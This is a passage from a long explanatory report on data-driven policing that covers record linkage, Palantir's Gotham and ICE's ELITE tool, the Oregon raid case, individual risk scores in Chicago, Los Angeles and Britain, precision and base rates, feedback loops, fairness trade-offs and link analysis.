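| Address | Differs | About 0.4 | 0.4 |

Together the three results multiply the odds by about 9.2 million. The starting odds were 1 to 10 million, so the final odds are about 0.92 to 1, which means a 48% probability that this is the right man. Among 10 million people, an average of 0.4 strangers will share his surname and birth date by chance, so five searches of this kind would turn up about two strangers.

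If one stranger in a hundred has the same first name and true matches agree on it 90% of the time, a matching first name raises the odds that the records belong to the same person to about 83 to 1. A bigger database lowers the odds. With 100 million people in it, the three results in the table alone would give odds of only about 0.09 to 1. An agency that keeps adding sources therefore needs stronger evidence for each match, because it is also adding strangers who resemble the person it wants.

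Multiplying across fields is valid only if the fields are independent. Among records of different people, for example, agreement on surname must not make agreement on address more likely. Families violate this assumption. Twins share a surname, a birth date and often an address, and the rule counts each agreement as new evidence. In practice the rule often still ranks pairs of records well, but the probability it gives can be much too high.

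Average values of u can also mislead. Officials who do not know someone's birth date may enter 1 January, a date common in refugees' papers. If one person in a thousand in a database has that date, agreement on it should multiply the odds of a match by 970, not 24,250. A program that uses the average will therefore overstate the odds of a match for people whose papers are least reliable.

### Choosing the threshold

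Fellegi and Sunter intended the software to leave some pairs of records undecided, which a clerk can then examine. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) explains that their method limits two kinds of error, joining different people's records and failing to join one person's, and then leaves as few pairs undecided as possible. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) describes the choice of thresholds as subjective.

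Splink usually matches records automatically, though in some uses it shows a list of possible matches to a member of staff, who decides. The Ministry of Justice cannot measure Splink's accuracy directly, because nobody has a list of which records truly match, and staff who label pairs by hand disagree with each other. The ministry also acknowledges that linkage may work less well for groups whose records have more typing errors or gaps. There is no complaints procedure for Splink itself, on the ground that it does not make decisions about individuals.

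That reasoning holds better for some uses than for others. A few wrong merges hardly affect an estimate of how long court cases take. But in a pilot in Essex, the ministry is using Splink to find the police reference numbers of people on probation, and staff send those numbers to the police every day to check for new arrests. A wrong match could make it look as if someone on probation had been arrested.

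### Objects and links in Gotham

Palantir's Gotham platform stores information in what the company calls "an object database backed by a dynamic ontology." The ontology lists the kinds of thing in the system, such as people, vehicles and phone numbers, and the ways they can be connected. According to Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs*, which covers Gotham's sister product, each row of an ordinary table becomes an object, each column a property of that object, and each relationship a link. A row in a vehicle register would become a car object, with its colour and plate number as properties and a link to its owner.

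An analyst can then open a man's file, follow a link to his car, and go from there to an address and the other people who live at it. But the data model does not determine whether two records describe the same man. A matching rule or a member of staff must decide that before the records can become one object. The analyst then sees a single person, and a match that was 48% likely looks the same as a certain one unless the system displays the probability. Splink can show exactly why it matched two records, but the ministry uses that feature mainly when designing and training its models.

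In Britain, Bedfordshire Police are testing Palantir software on data from nine forces in a project called Nectar. According to documents obtained by Liberty Investigates, the project combines crime records with financial and other information to build profiles of suspects and of people "about to commit a criminal offence." It also covers victims, witnesses and children. Palantir denies that this is predictive policing. David Davis, a Conservative MP, worries that software for mapping criminal networks will flag people unconnected to any crime. In 2023, Germany's constitutional court struck down two states' rules for this sort of police data analysis.

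### ELITE's map of people to arrest

ELITE is Palantir's address-finding tool for ICE. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, published in January 2026, describes a leaked user guide and sworn testimony that give a rare view of how officers use joined records. The addresses come from sources including the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicaid; the citizenship agency USCIS; and "CLEAR," apparently a Thomson Reuters data product. Language models also extract addresses from warrants and criminal records, according to *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, the Department of Homeland Security's inventory entry for the tool.

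An officer sees possible targets as pins on a map and can filter them by criteria such as criminal history, or draw a shape to select everyone inside it. Clicking on a person opens a dossier with their name, photograph, birth date, address and Alien Number, the code the government assigns to each immigrant. That number makes it fairly easy to join one immigration file to another. A data broker's file would not normally include it, so software would have to match that file on details like name and birth date.

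Each address has a confidence score out of 100, based on where the address came from and how recent it is. The guide's examples are 98.95 and 77.25. If the lower score were a true probability, about 23 of every 100 such addresses would be wrong. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) point out in *From Records to Raids* that the public record has no information on ELITE's accuracy, so nobody outside the government can tell whether the score is a true probability. As the guide describes it, the score rates only the address, not whether the records in the dossier belong to one person or whether that person can lawfully be deported.

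ELITE is one of several Palantir tools used in immigration enforcement. ICE investigators have long used the company's case-management system, and a newer platform called ImmigrationOS helps choose targets and track people who leave the country on their own. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* describes another tool, which sorts incoming tips. Mathews (2025), in *New contract shows Palantir is working on a tech platform*, reported that Palantir had also begun working for USCIS, which had referred dozens of people to ICE that autumn. Cox (2026), in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*, found procurement records showing that ICE plans to add more commercial data.

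### The raid in Woodburn

On 30 October 2025, immigration officers waited in unmarked cars outside an apartment complex in Woodburn, Oregon. They stopped a van, broke its window and arrested a 45-year-old woman identified in court papers as M-J-M-A-. Her lawyers say officers arrested more than 30 other people in the same operation.

One of the officers, identified as JB, testified that ELITE shows how many people live in an area and how likely they are to be there. He said officers would choose a denser area over a single house where the target had perhaps a 10% chance of living. He said the raid was based on an "ELITE lead." *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) reports that JB also said he did not know what data or evidence the system's recommendations were based on.

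Judge Mustafa Kasubhai examined this testimony in a February 2026 opinion. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that ELITE plotted people with an "immigration nexus," which could mean little more than earlier contact with the immigration authorities and could cover people who had since become US citizens. The judge also cited testimony that the leads were, "generally speaking," "not accurate." Officers had followed the van because its registered owner was on a target list, without confirming who was driving. After the stop, they ran the woman's face through another app. It returned a "similar person," and a second search returned somebody else.

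Kasubhai barred warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon unless the officer first finds probable cause to believe the person is likely to escape before a warrant can be obtained. The government appealed in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The order concerns how officers make arrests and does not restrict ELITE.

Palantir describes ELITE as a way to locate specific people and denies that it is for finding places where ICE might detain many people. JB, however, described using it to find such places, though one raid cannot show how ICE uses the tool across the country. According to EFF, the user guide also tells officers how to turn off filters and display everyone in a "Special Operations" dataset, a group that ICE's leadership has selected.

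The other description comes from DHS, which classed ELITE as "not high-impact" and so exempted it from extra risk controls. It reasoned that the tool only supplies addresses, which officers check before they act. Under the user guide, officers must confirm that each target can be deported. The reasoning is plausible for arresting a particular person after such a check, but it does not fit choosing which apartment complex to send officers to.

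### The person in the wrong file

In 2011, a California car dealer refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report listed him as a possible match for a name on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The credit bureau, TransUnion, had compared only first and last names. More than 8,000 people had similar alerts in their files, and a jury found that TransUnion had not taken reasonable care.

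A wrong merge could put another person's deportation order or criminal conviction in someone's immigration file. A missed match can be just as harmful. If the record of a woman's citizenship stays separate from her old immigration file, the old file still makes her look deportable. Palantir says ELITE's data helps officers check whether a court has halted a removal or a person's status prevents it. These checks protect people only if the software has attached those records to the right file.

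When an address is out of date, armed officers go to the home of whoever lives there now. The new tenants may have no connection to the target, but the officers may ask about their status too. Correcting the address in one database does not necessarily correct the copies, and the next update can bring the error back. Staff can record a manual override in Splink to stop a known mistake from recurring, but somebody has to notice the mistake first, and the person concerned usually cannot see the file.

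Palantir responds that better data leads to fewer mistakes. On an internal page quoted in Wired's *Palantir Defends Work With ICE to Staff Following Killing of Alex Pretti*, the company acknowledges reports of US citizens being detained but argues that its software can help officers make "more precise, informed decisions." This may well be true of any single visit, since careful linkage is more accurate than an officer's guess, but the total number of mistakes can still rise. If software halves the error rate but lets officers make three times as many visits, they will go to 50% more wrong addresses.

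### Who controls the data, and what outsiders can check

In a statement to NPR, Palantir defended its data handling by saying that its customers "control their own data and manage access to that data." In its letter to EFF, the company says that it keeps each customer's system separate, that legal agreements govern any sharing between departments, and that an "indelible audit log" records everything users do. It also denies involvement in any database of protesters.

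The states' lawsuit over Medicaid data shows the limits of customer control. Michigan Public's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a federal judge allowed health officials to give ICE certain details from Medicaid files. The following month, officials improperly sent data on millions of people to ICE, which passed it to Palantir. The public learned of this in July, when more than 20 state attorneys general described it in a court filing. Palantir told NPR that the dataset had been purged. Palantir may have followed ICE's instructions throughout, but ICE had given it data that ICE was not supposed to have. Keeping customers' systems separate does not protect records that one agency has already given to another.

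Like Flock's search log, the audit log can help catch misuse, but it cannot show whether the address an officer found was correct. Loftus (2026) reports in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that ELITE is standard on every deportation officer's phone and that some recruits could use it before passing their background checks. He also found that the government had never published the privacy assessment the law requires for the tool. When EFF asked Palantir what reports of misuse it had received and what it had changed as a result, the company gave no specific examples.

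Outsiders can read the user guide, the Oregon testimony and the government's inventory entry, but not the audit logs or the rules for matching records. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public record of a formal matching agreement between the agencies. Federal law requires such an agreement for certain data-matching programs, along with notice to the people affected and a chance to correct errors before an agency acts against them. It is unclear whether ELITE is one of those programs.

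ICE could test the confidence scores without revealing anything about its targets. It already pays private investigators to verify addresses, so it could publish how often they found the person at addresses ELITE had scored around 77.

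## Scoring people for the risk of crime

Once an agency has combined its records into a file on each person, software can use that file to calculate a risk score, which estimates how likely the person is to commit a certain kind of crime, or to be a victim of one, within a set period. Courts and probation services have long used such scores to manage people already convicted. In the early 2010s, a few American police departments began scoring people who were not serving any sentence.

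### How officials build a score

The most detailed public account of this kind of scoring comes from the British project that Open Rights Group campaigned against. Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service*, tried to predict which people known to the probation service in England and Wales would commit serious violence. They had to make four decisions that anyone building a score faces.

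The score predicts whether a person will be convicted of a non-sexual offence that caused death or serious harm. Of the 274,811 people in the study, 4.2% had such a conviction between January 2015 and January 2024. The nine-year period gave the software enough cases to learn from, but it also means that a high score doesn't show that someone is likely to offend in the next month. Convictions also leave out violence that the police never solve, so a man who stabs somebody and is never caught is classed with people who harmed no one.

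The team also had to choose the features, the facts about each person that go into the score. It started with more than 1,500 variables from probation, prison and police systems, and its main models used 40. Age, age at first punishment and the rate of past offending counted heavily. Violence in prison was an especially strong predictor for men. Men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff were four times as likely as the average person in the study to commit serious violence later. The team used ethnicity only to test the results for bias, and left out addresses.

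Training sets the weight of each feature. In logistic regression, the standard method, each feature multiplies the odds of the outcome by some factor, much as each matching field does in Splink. The software adjusts these factors until the predicted probabilities fit past cases as closely as possible. Because a model can learn chance patterns in its training data, the team held back 15% of the people for a final test. It compared logistic regression with two newer machine-learning methods. The newer methods ranked men by risk only slightly better, scoring 0.139 and 0.140 against 0.137 for logistic regression, on a measure where random scores would get 0.045. Adding records from two local police forces, which included dropped charges, brought no significant improvement, but the records covered too few people for a firm test.

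Lastly, someone must choose the cut-off above which a person counts as high risk. The team used the threshold from an existing probation tool. Among people whose data had not been used to build the model, 18% of the men it placed above the threshold were later convicted of serious violence, compared with 4.5% of the women. The published results imply that the model flagged only about a fifth of the men who were later convicted of serious violence. A lower cut-off would have flagged more of these men, but it would also have wrongly flagged more people.

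### What became of the British project

The ministry first called this work the Homicide Prediction Project, then renamed it "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment", according to Computing's *Government’s 'murder prediction' tool is based on ‘racist’ data*. Statewatch, a civil-liberties group, made it public in April 2025 with papers it had obtained through freedom of information requests. One was an agreement with Greater Manchester Police to share data on 100,000 to 500,000 people, including "health markers" on mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability. The papers also mentioned "future operationalisation", which sounds like a plan to use the system.

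The Ministry of Justice has consistently called the project research. In its *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023), a reply to questions about the project, officials wrote that the work was "for research purposes only", that no assessment would affect any individual, and that they had no plans to give predictions to the police. In a second reply, *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2024), they added that nobody had carried out an internal review.

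The two sides also disagree about whose data the ministry used. Statewatch says the Manchester records covered victims, witnesses and missing people as well as suspects. The ministry says it acquired police data only on the people in its study, all of whom had a conviction. Both could be partly right, since a convicted person can also be a victim or a witness. But Setchi and colleagues had local police data on only about 8% of their study group, some 23,000 people from two forces. That is far below even the lower figure in the agreement.

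The ministry published the finished study in December 2025, and the model is not in use. Health information mattered little for men, as none of their 100 strongest predictors was a health variable. Setchi and colleagues want the ministry to add prison behaviour to its existing risk tools, which already inform reports to judges and the supervision of offenders. They also encourage police forces to develop their own scores for people with at least one conviction. The findings could affect individuals even if nobody runs the model again. The EU bans some predictions about individuals, but Britain is not a member.

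### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago's police scored people from 2012 to 2019, with $3.8 million in federal grants. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) describes how the scoring worked. The scores estimated a person's risk of becoming "party to violence" within 18 months, which meant shooting somebody or getting shot. The department removed the names from its records and sent the records to researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology, who calculated the scores. The department then put the names back.

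The first version relied on a person's ties to homicide victims through past arrests. By the fifth, the researchers used eight features:

- times the person had been shot
- times the person had been a victim of aggravated battery or assault
- age at latest arrest
- arrests for violent incidents
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
- narcotics arrests
- gang affiliation
- whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling

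Younger people got higher scores. According to the City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List*, a public version of the data without names, the scores reflected a person's probability of involvement in a shooting. But they ran from 0 to 500 and were not percentages, so an officer could not tell from a score of 400 how likely that person was to be involved in a shooting.

Everyone arrested in the previous four years received a score, whatever the charge, including driving offences. By July 2018, 399,412 people had one. A gunshot victim with no arrests had no score, because the police gave identity numbers only to people they had arrested. The cut-off for special police attention was also unclear. Upturn (2017), a group that studies technology and civil rights, noted that nobody outside could tell whether 426, 1,400 or 30,000 people received it.

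The score had a more basic flaw as a guide to action, because it gave the same kind of number to a likely victim and a likely gunman. Officers used it to help select people for visits that offered social services, and it was also one possible criterion for a program that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders. From 2015, officers also wrote scores into arrest reports, where prosecutors could read them.

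The Chicago Office of Inspector General called the scores unreliable as a basis for police work, though it did not test their statistical accuracy. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so by the end they did not reflect anything people had done in more than two years. Some records showed crimes by people who had already died, and others listed more weapons offences in four years than in the ten-year period that included those four. An arrest raised a person's score even if prosecutors dropped the case or a jury acquitted.

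Some officers also mistook a score for a sign of gang membership. Researchers had calculated scores for nearly everybody with a recent arrest, and about 16% of the people with scores were confirmed gang members. But one district commander put the share of gang members and associates at 95%, and an intelligence officer thought that everyone with a score was in a gang. The department shut the program down in November 2019.

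### The Los Angeles point system

The Los Angeles police program LASER, which started in one police area in 2011, scored people by adding up points. It was named by analogy with surgery, with the police "extracting" violent offenders from a neighbourhood. Analysts searched arrest reports and field interview cards for people connected with guns or violence, then totalled each person's points. The *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, lists the points.

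| Factor | Points at the start | Points from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 | 5 |
| On parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Guns | 5 for any past arrest with a handgun | 5 for each incident involving a gun in the last two years |
| Violence | 5 for any violent crime on record | 5 for each violent-crime arrest in the last two years |
| "Quality" police contacts in the last two years | 1 each | 1 each |

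The five-point values were round numbers fixed in advance, whereas Chicago's researchers fitted a model to past cases. Under the 2017 rules, one arrest for armed robbery was worth ten points because it counted as both a violent arrest and a gun incident. The 12 people with the highest totals in each area became "Chronic Offenders". Because the cut-off was a rank, 12 people had to be listed even in a quiet area, and someone could make the list there with a total too low to make it elsewhere.

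Although the formula was simple, it was applied inconsistently. The program's documents did not define "gang member" or "quality contact", though staff explained that the second meant an interview card about an incident involving a gun. Inspectors visited eight areas and found that five took names from officers' informal suggestions. Three of those five calculated the points afterwards in order to enter the person in the database, so the score only gave a numerical appearance to a choice an officer had already made. Two areas did not use the points at all, and three included people who had been arrested only for property crimes.

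### Why most flags are wrong

Serious violence is rare, so even a carefully built score can flag more people wrongly than correctly. This can happen when the score flags most of the people who will be involved in violence and only a small share of the much larger group who will not.

Suppose a tool scores 100,000 people, of whom 500 will be involved in a shooting. It flags 80% of those 500 and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

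| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will be involved in a shooting | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Will not | 4,975 | 94,525 | 99,500 |
| Total | 5,375 | 94,625 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,375 people flagged, 400 will be involved in a shooting, so the precision, or the share of flags that are right, is about 7%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a population of any size. The chance that a person is both flagged and involved in a shooting can be worked out in two ways. One is to multiply the base rate by the share of such people the tool catches. The other is to multiply the share of everybody flagged by the precision. Setting the two equal and dividing by the share flagged gives:

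precision = (share caught × base rate) ÷ (share caught × base rate + share wrongly flagged × (1 − base rate))

Here that is (0.80 × 0.005) ÷ (0.80 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.995), or 0.074.

The tool's flags are wrong 93% of the time, but the same result also means that a flagged person's risk is about 15 times the average. Sellers could truthfully call the tool 95% accurate, since it classifies 94,925 people correctly, but a tool that flagged nobody would be 99.5% accurate. The British model was also less accurate than flagging nobody. It classified 93.5% of the unseen men correctly, while predicting that no man would commit serious violence would have been right about 95.5% of the time.

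Raising the cut-off improves precision, but the tool misses more of the people who will be involved. If a stricter setting flagged 30% of those people and 0.5% of the others, it would produce 150 right flags and about 500 wrong ones. Precision would rise to 23%, and the tool would miss 350 people.

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a RAND evaluation of Chicago's 2013 pilot, reports what happened over the following year to the 426 people on the pilot's list. The program's developers later claimed much better results for an improved version. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski, Jelveh and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate model trained on Chicago police records of almost 644,000 people to predict who would be shot.

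| Who was flagged | Outcome | Share who met it |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago pilot list, 426 people | Victim of a shooting or arrested for one, within a year | 6.8% |
| Top 400 in a later Chicago version (developers' figure) | Involved in gun violence within 18 months | 29% |
| Top 500 in Heller and colleagues' model | Shot within 18 months | 13% |
| British men above the cut-off | Convicted of serious violence within nine years | 18% |
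| British women above the cut-off | Convicted of serious violence within nine years | 4.5% |

The outcomes and periods differ too much for a ranking. Heller and colleagues' result is impressive by the standards of the field, because the top 500 people faced about 130 times the average Chicagoan's risk of being shot, but 87% of them were not shot in that time. An officer could not conclude from any of these figures that a particular person on the list was probably about to shoot someone or be shot.

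### Whether the programs reduced crime

Even an accurate list is useless if the police do nothing helpful with it. In the Chicago pilot, Saunders and colleagues compared the 426 people on the list with similar people who were not on it, which was possible because the police had left off some people with high scores. The researchers weighted the comparison group to match on age, arrests, contacts with police and other measures. People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed over the next year. Homicides in the city fell, but they had been falling before the list came out.

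People on the list were about 50% more likely than the comparison group to have an officer record a contact with them. They were also 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although this figure rests on nine people against five. The police suggested this was because officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. That may have solved some cases. But the first version of the model predicted who would become a homicide victim, so officers were treating people as suspects because they had been rated at risk of being killed.

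The pilot was a weak test of prediction. Commanders received no specific instructions on what to do with the names, and more than two-thirds of the presentations the researchers watched at police management meetings did not mention the list. Only one of the 22 districts sent people letters and visited them to offer services. Three people on the list were murdered, out of 405 murders in the city that year, so saving one or two of them would not have been statistically detectable. The safest conclusion is that giving officers a list and telling them to make contact did no measurable good.

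The evidence from Los Angeles is thinner. LASER's own research partner reported that homicides in Newton, the first area to use it, fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. Homicides in a single area can vary widely from year to year, and the program also sent extra patrols to hot spots, so the fall is weak evidence about the effect of scoring people. The inspector general found no later studies, and found that most Chronic Offenders had few or no contacts with the police, who often reported being unable to find them.

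More rigorous research exists on maps, which flag places rather than people. A trial in Los Angeles found that mapping software forecast crime better than human analysts and that patrols based on its forecasts reduced crime. The software's developers helped write up that trial. RAND's trial in Shreveport found no significant fall in crime. Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup (2023), in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes*, compared 23,631 predictions that Geolitica, formerly PredPol, made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018 with crimes later reported there. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate below half a percent.

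The journalists examined predictions for places in Plainfield that officers had not patrolled, so patrols scaring criminals away, the reason police sometimes give when a forecast fails, cannot explain the result. Their figure still lacks a comparison with blocks the software did not mark. Each prediction named a type of crime in a small area during a short period, and such crimes are rare almost anywhere, so the marked blocks could have been riskier than others and still quiet nearly all the time. Even so, an officer who followed the software when deciding where to spend a shift would have found almost nothing.

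Newer trials test the police response separately from the forecast. In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe et al. tested whether telling officers about predicted areas or assigning a dedicated car to them could reduce crime. Where a marked car patrolled, property crime was about 31% lower than expected, but crime in such small areas was too rare for the difference to be statistically significant. Unmarked cars and telling officers about the areas had no meaningful effect. This fits older research on hot spots, in which visible patrols reduced crime. It does not support scoring individuals, because a police car cannot deter a particular person in the same way.

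### When patrols create their own evidence

Open Rights Group argues that over-policed communities are more likely to be marked as risky, which leads to more policing of the same people. Officers sent to a neighbourhood because of a software forecast find crimes they would otherwise have missed, and those crimes enter the records used for the next forecast, creating a feedback loop.

In *To predict and serve?*, Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) simulated predictive policing of drug offences in Oakland, California. Health surveys suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police had recorded drug crimes mostly in poorer and less white neighbourhoods. When the researchers ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records, it directed officers to those neighbourhoods, so that Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white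 residents. When they also assumed that patrols would find 20% more crime wherever they went, the algorithm assigned a steadily higher probability of crime to the areas it had originally selected.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler, Neville and colleagues, 2018) explains mathematically why predictive policing can keep sending police back to the same district. In its model, an urn holds red balls for one district and blue balls for another. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the district of that colour and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour, which makes them more likely to return to that district.

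If two districts have the same amount of crime, the split of patrols drifts to an arbitrary proportion rather than an even one, depending on the starting conditions and chance in the first few rounds. If one district has slightly more crime, so that patrols find something there on 11 days in 100 instead of 10, it eventually gets practically all the patrols. Adding more data does not fix the problem, because the data comes from wherever the police already go. The proposed remedy is to discount discoveries in places that police visit often, so that a crime found on a rare visit counts for more than one found on a routine patrol.

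The strength of this feedback loop depends on how a crime enters the records. Police discover most drug offences themselves, so drug records are highly vulnerable. Residents report burglaries whether or not an officer is nearby, which weakens the loop, though Ensign and colleagues found that reports do not remove it. Records of shootings are the least vulnerable, because wounded people go to hospital and murders seldom go unnoticed. Chicago's final model dropped narcotics arrests and gang affiliation, two of the features that depend most on where officers look.

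*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018), however, found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests during the Los Angeles mapping trial between days when officers used the algorithm and days when they used analysts' maps. This suggests that the software did not worsen any racial bias in arrests in the short run. It cannot show that the existing pattern was fair, because the algorithm and the analysts both relied on police records.

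A feedback loop can also form around a person. In Los Angeles, officers received bulletins naming Chronic Offenders to seek out, and a later interview card about a gun incident could add a point to the same person's score. In Chicago, people on the pilot list had more recorded contacts but no statistically significant rise in arrests overall, and arrests were what raised the later scores. Such a loop is plausible, but the Chicago data does not show that it occurred there.

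### Why a score cannot be fair in every sense

The ACLU of Illinois objected that Chicago's databases disproportionately covered people of colour. The city's inspector general noted that their racial breakdown matched that of the city's arrests. That match explains the disparity but does not justify it, because arrests partly reflect where police choose to patrol. Leaving race out of the inputs does not solve the problem, since an arrest record can carry much of the same information.

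The dispute became mathematical in 2016, over COMPAS, a score that American courts use on people already charged with a crime. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) checked its results in a Florida county. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, and both claims were essentially correct.

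Northpointe was defending calibration. A score is calibrated if people reoffend at the rate it predicts, so that, for example, 20% of those given a 20% risk do so, and this holds within each racial group. ProPublica was demanding equal error rates, meaning that people who will not offend should be equally likely to be wrongly flagged whatever their group, and people who will offend should be equally likely to be missed.

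As an example of the conflict, suppose there are two groups of 10,000 people, and 4% of the first and 1% of the second will be involved in violence. In both groups, the tool flags half of the people who will be involved, and one in five of its flags is correct.

| | Higher base rate | Lower base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Will be involved | 400 | 100 |
| Right flags | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong flags | 800 | 200 |
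| Will not be involved | 9,600 | 9,900 |
| Share of these wrongly flagged | 8.3% | 2.0% |

A person who will not commit a crime is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. This gap follows from the groups' different base rates, even though nobody programmed the tool to treat them differently.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict is general, and Alexandra Chouldechova reached a closely related result at about the same time. The core of the proof is short. Let p be a group's base rate. Let x be the average score of its members who will do the predicted thing, and y the average score of those who will not. If the scores are calibrated, the average score of the whole group must equal its base rate:

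p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

Rearranged, this gives:

y = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − x)

Equal treatment of errors requires that people who will offend get the same average score in both groups, and that people who won't offend do too. If the groups offend at different rates, a calibrated tool can meet this requirement only by predicting perfectly, giving everyone who will offend a score of 100% and everyone else a score of zero. Any real tool used on such groups must therefore give up calibration or equal error rates.

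In an official fairness check, Setchi and colleagues compared the share of people wrongly flagged in five ethnic groups and found no clear differences "once controlled for differences in prevalence" and in features such as age. Adjusting for prevalence, or the base rate, removes the gap that the theorem predicts, so the check cannot show whether people from a group with a higher recorded rate are more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. Statewatch points to the ministry's earlier research, which found that its existing tools predicted less accurately for Black offenders than for white ones.

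The theorem takes the base rates as given, and they may be wrong. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, a score trained on arrests can be perfectly calibrated to arrests while overstating that group's share of actual crime. Predicting an outcome less affected by police bias can reduce this error. Heller and colleagues predicted who would be shot, which police bias affects much less than it affects arrests, and found that the racial make-up of predicted and actual victims was almost identical. A different gap remained because their model could score only people with police records, and Black men who were shot were more likely than other victims to have one.

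### Sending help instead of police

The best case for scoring people is that a flag can be used to offer help, such as a job or counselling, even though most flags will be wrong. Someone who was never going to be shot loses nothing by getting such an offer. Saunders and colleagues likewise argue that false positives matter little when the response is benign and cheap but can become "a huge problem" when it is invasive. A 13% chance of being shot is an excellent reason to offer a man help, but it does little to justify stopping him on the street. Heller and colleagues calculated that a city could justify spending up to $123,500 on each of the 500 people they ranked at highest risk if a program halved that person's risk of being shot.

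Using risk scores to offer help instead of to direct police attention makes the fairness problem less serious. Errors then mainly hurt the people the tool misses rather than those it wrongly flags, and a group that is flagged more often gets more help.

*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller, Kapustin and colleagues, 2024) reports on a large Chicago trial that tested whether the help works. The program, READI, offered men at high risk an 18-month job along with cognitive behavioural therapy. An algorithm picked some of the candidates, and outreach workers and prison re-entry staff picked others. Researchers then randomly assigned 2,456 men to receive the offer or not. The control group had 11 shooting or homicide victimisations per 100 men over 20 months, which shows that both people and software could find men in danger.

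The trial found no statistically significant change in its main measure, which combined three kinds of serious violence. But among the men whom outreach workers had referred, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79%, and the men were victims of such attacks 43% less often. These gains were concentrated among the referred men whom the algorithm also rated as high risk. An outreach worker may know who is ready to accept a job, which police records do not show. The trial therefore supports using a score alongside people who know the neighbourhood more than it supports using a score alone.

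The harder problem is keeping a list made to help people from becoming a list of suspects. Chicago's program included visits that offered social services, but under police rules, people who received a visit could face harsher charges if officers arrested them again. Every sworn officer could look up the scores. In Pasco County, Florida, deputies repeatedly visited the homes of people on a list of likely offenders. A health or social agency could avoid much of this by holding the scores itself and refusing to share them with police or prosecutors, although it would still need police records to calculate them.

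## Flagging people through their connections

The first version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List relied on people's ties to homicide victims, so a person's place on it depended on whom the police had arrested them with. This is a form of link analysis, which represents people as points and their contacts as lines, then searches or ranks the network. Detectives did this on paper charts long before computers. Software can do it for hundreds of thousands of people at once and can flag someone for their position in the network even when their own record contains nothing suspicious.

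### What counts as a link

Almost any record that names two people can link them. An arrest report links people arrested together, a phone bill links a caller to the person who answered, and a bank transfer links the payer to the payee. Two names on one airline booking suggest that the pair travelled together, as do two cars that repeatedly pass the same plate readers seconds apart. A social media follow is also a link, even if the account owners have never met. Programs such as Palantir's Gotham store links like these alongside records of the people they connect.

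Analysts usually give each link a weight. The simplest weight is the number of contacts, so 40 calls count more than one. An analyst may also discount old contacts, or treat a joint arrest as stronger evidence than an online follow. How many follows equal one joint arrest is a judgment call, so two analysts with the same records can produce different networks.

Once the network is built, an analyst can look up a suspect's contacts or find the shortest chain of connections between two people. Analysts also commonly ask which members keep a group connected and where one group ends and the next begins.

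### Degree, betweenness and communities

Suppose the police have phone records for five people. Ana, Ben and Cara have all called each other, Cara has also called Dev, and Dev has called Eli.

A person's degree is the number of links they have. Betweenness measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Ana and Ben can each reach Dev only through Cara, and Eli only through Cara and then Dev. Cara reaches Eli through Dev. Cara therefore lies on four of these paths and Dev on three. If two shortest paths connect the same pair of people, each counts as half.

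| Person | Degree | Betweenness | Betweenness if Ana and Eli have also spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Ben | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cara | 3 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Dev | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Eli | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Dev has no more contacts than Ana or Ben, but his betweenness makes him look like a go-between. The last column shows how much one missing link can change that score. If Ana and Eli talk on an app that the police can't see, Dev's true score is 0.5 instead of 3. Both measures are based on police records, and the police have more records on the people they stop most often. Those people will tend to have more recorded links, whether or not they know more people.

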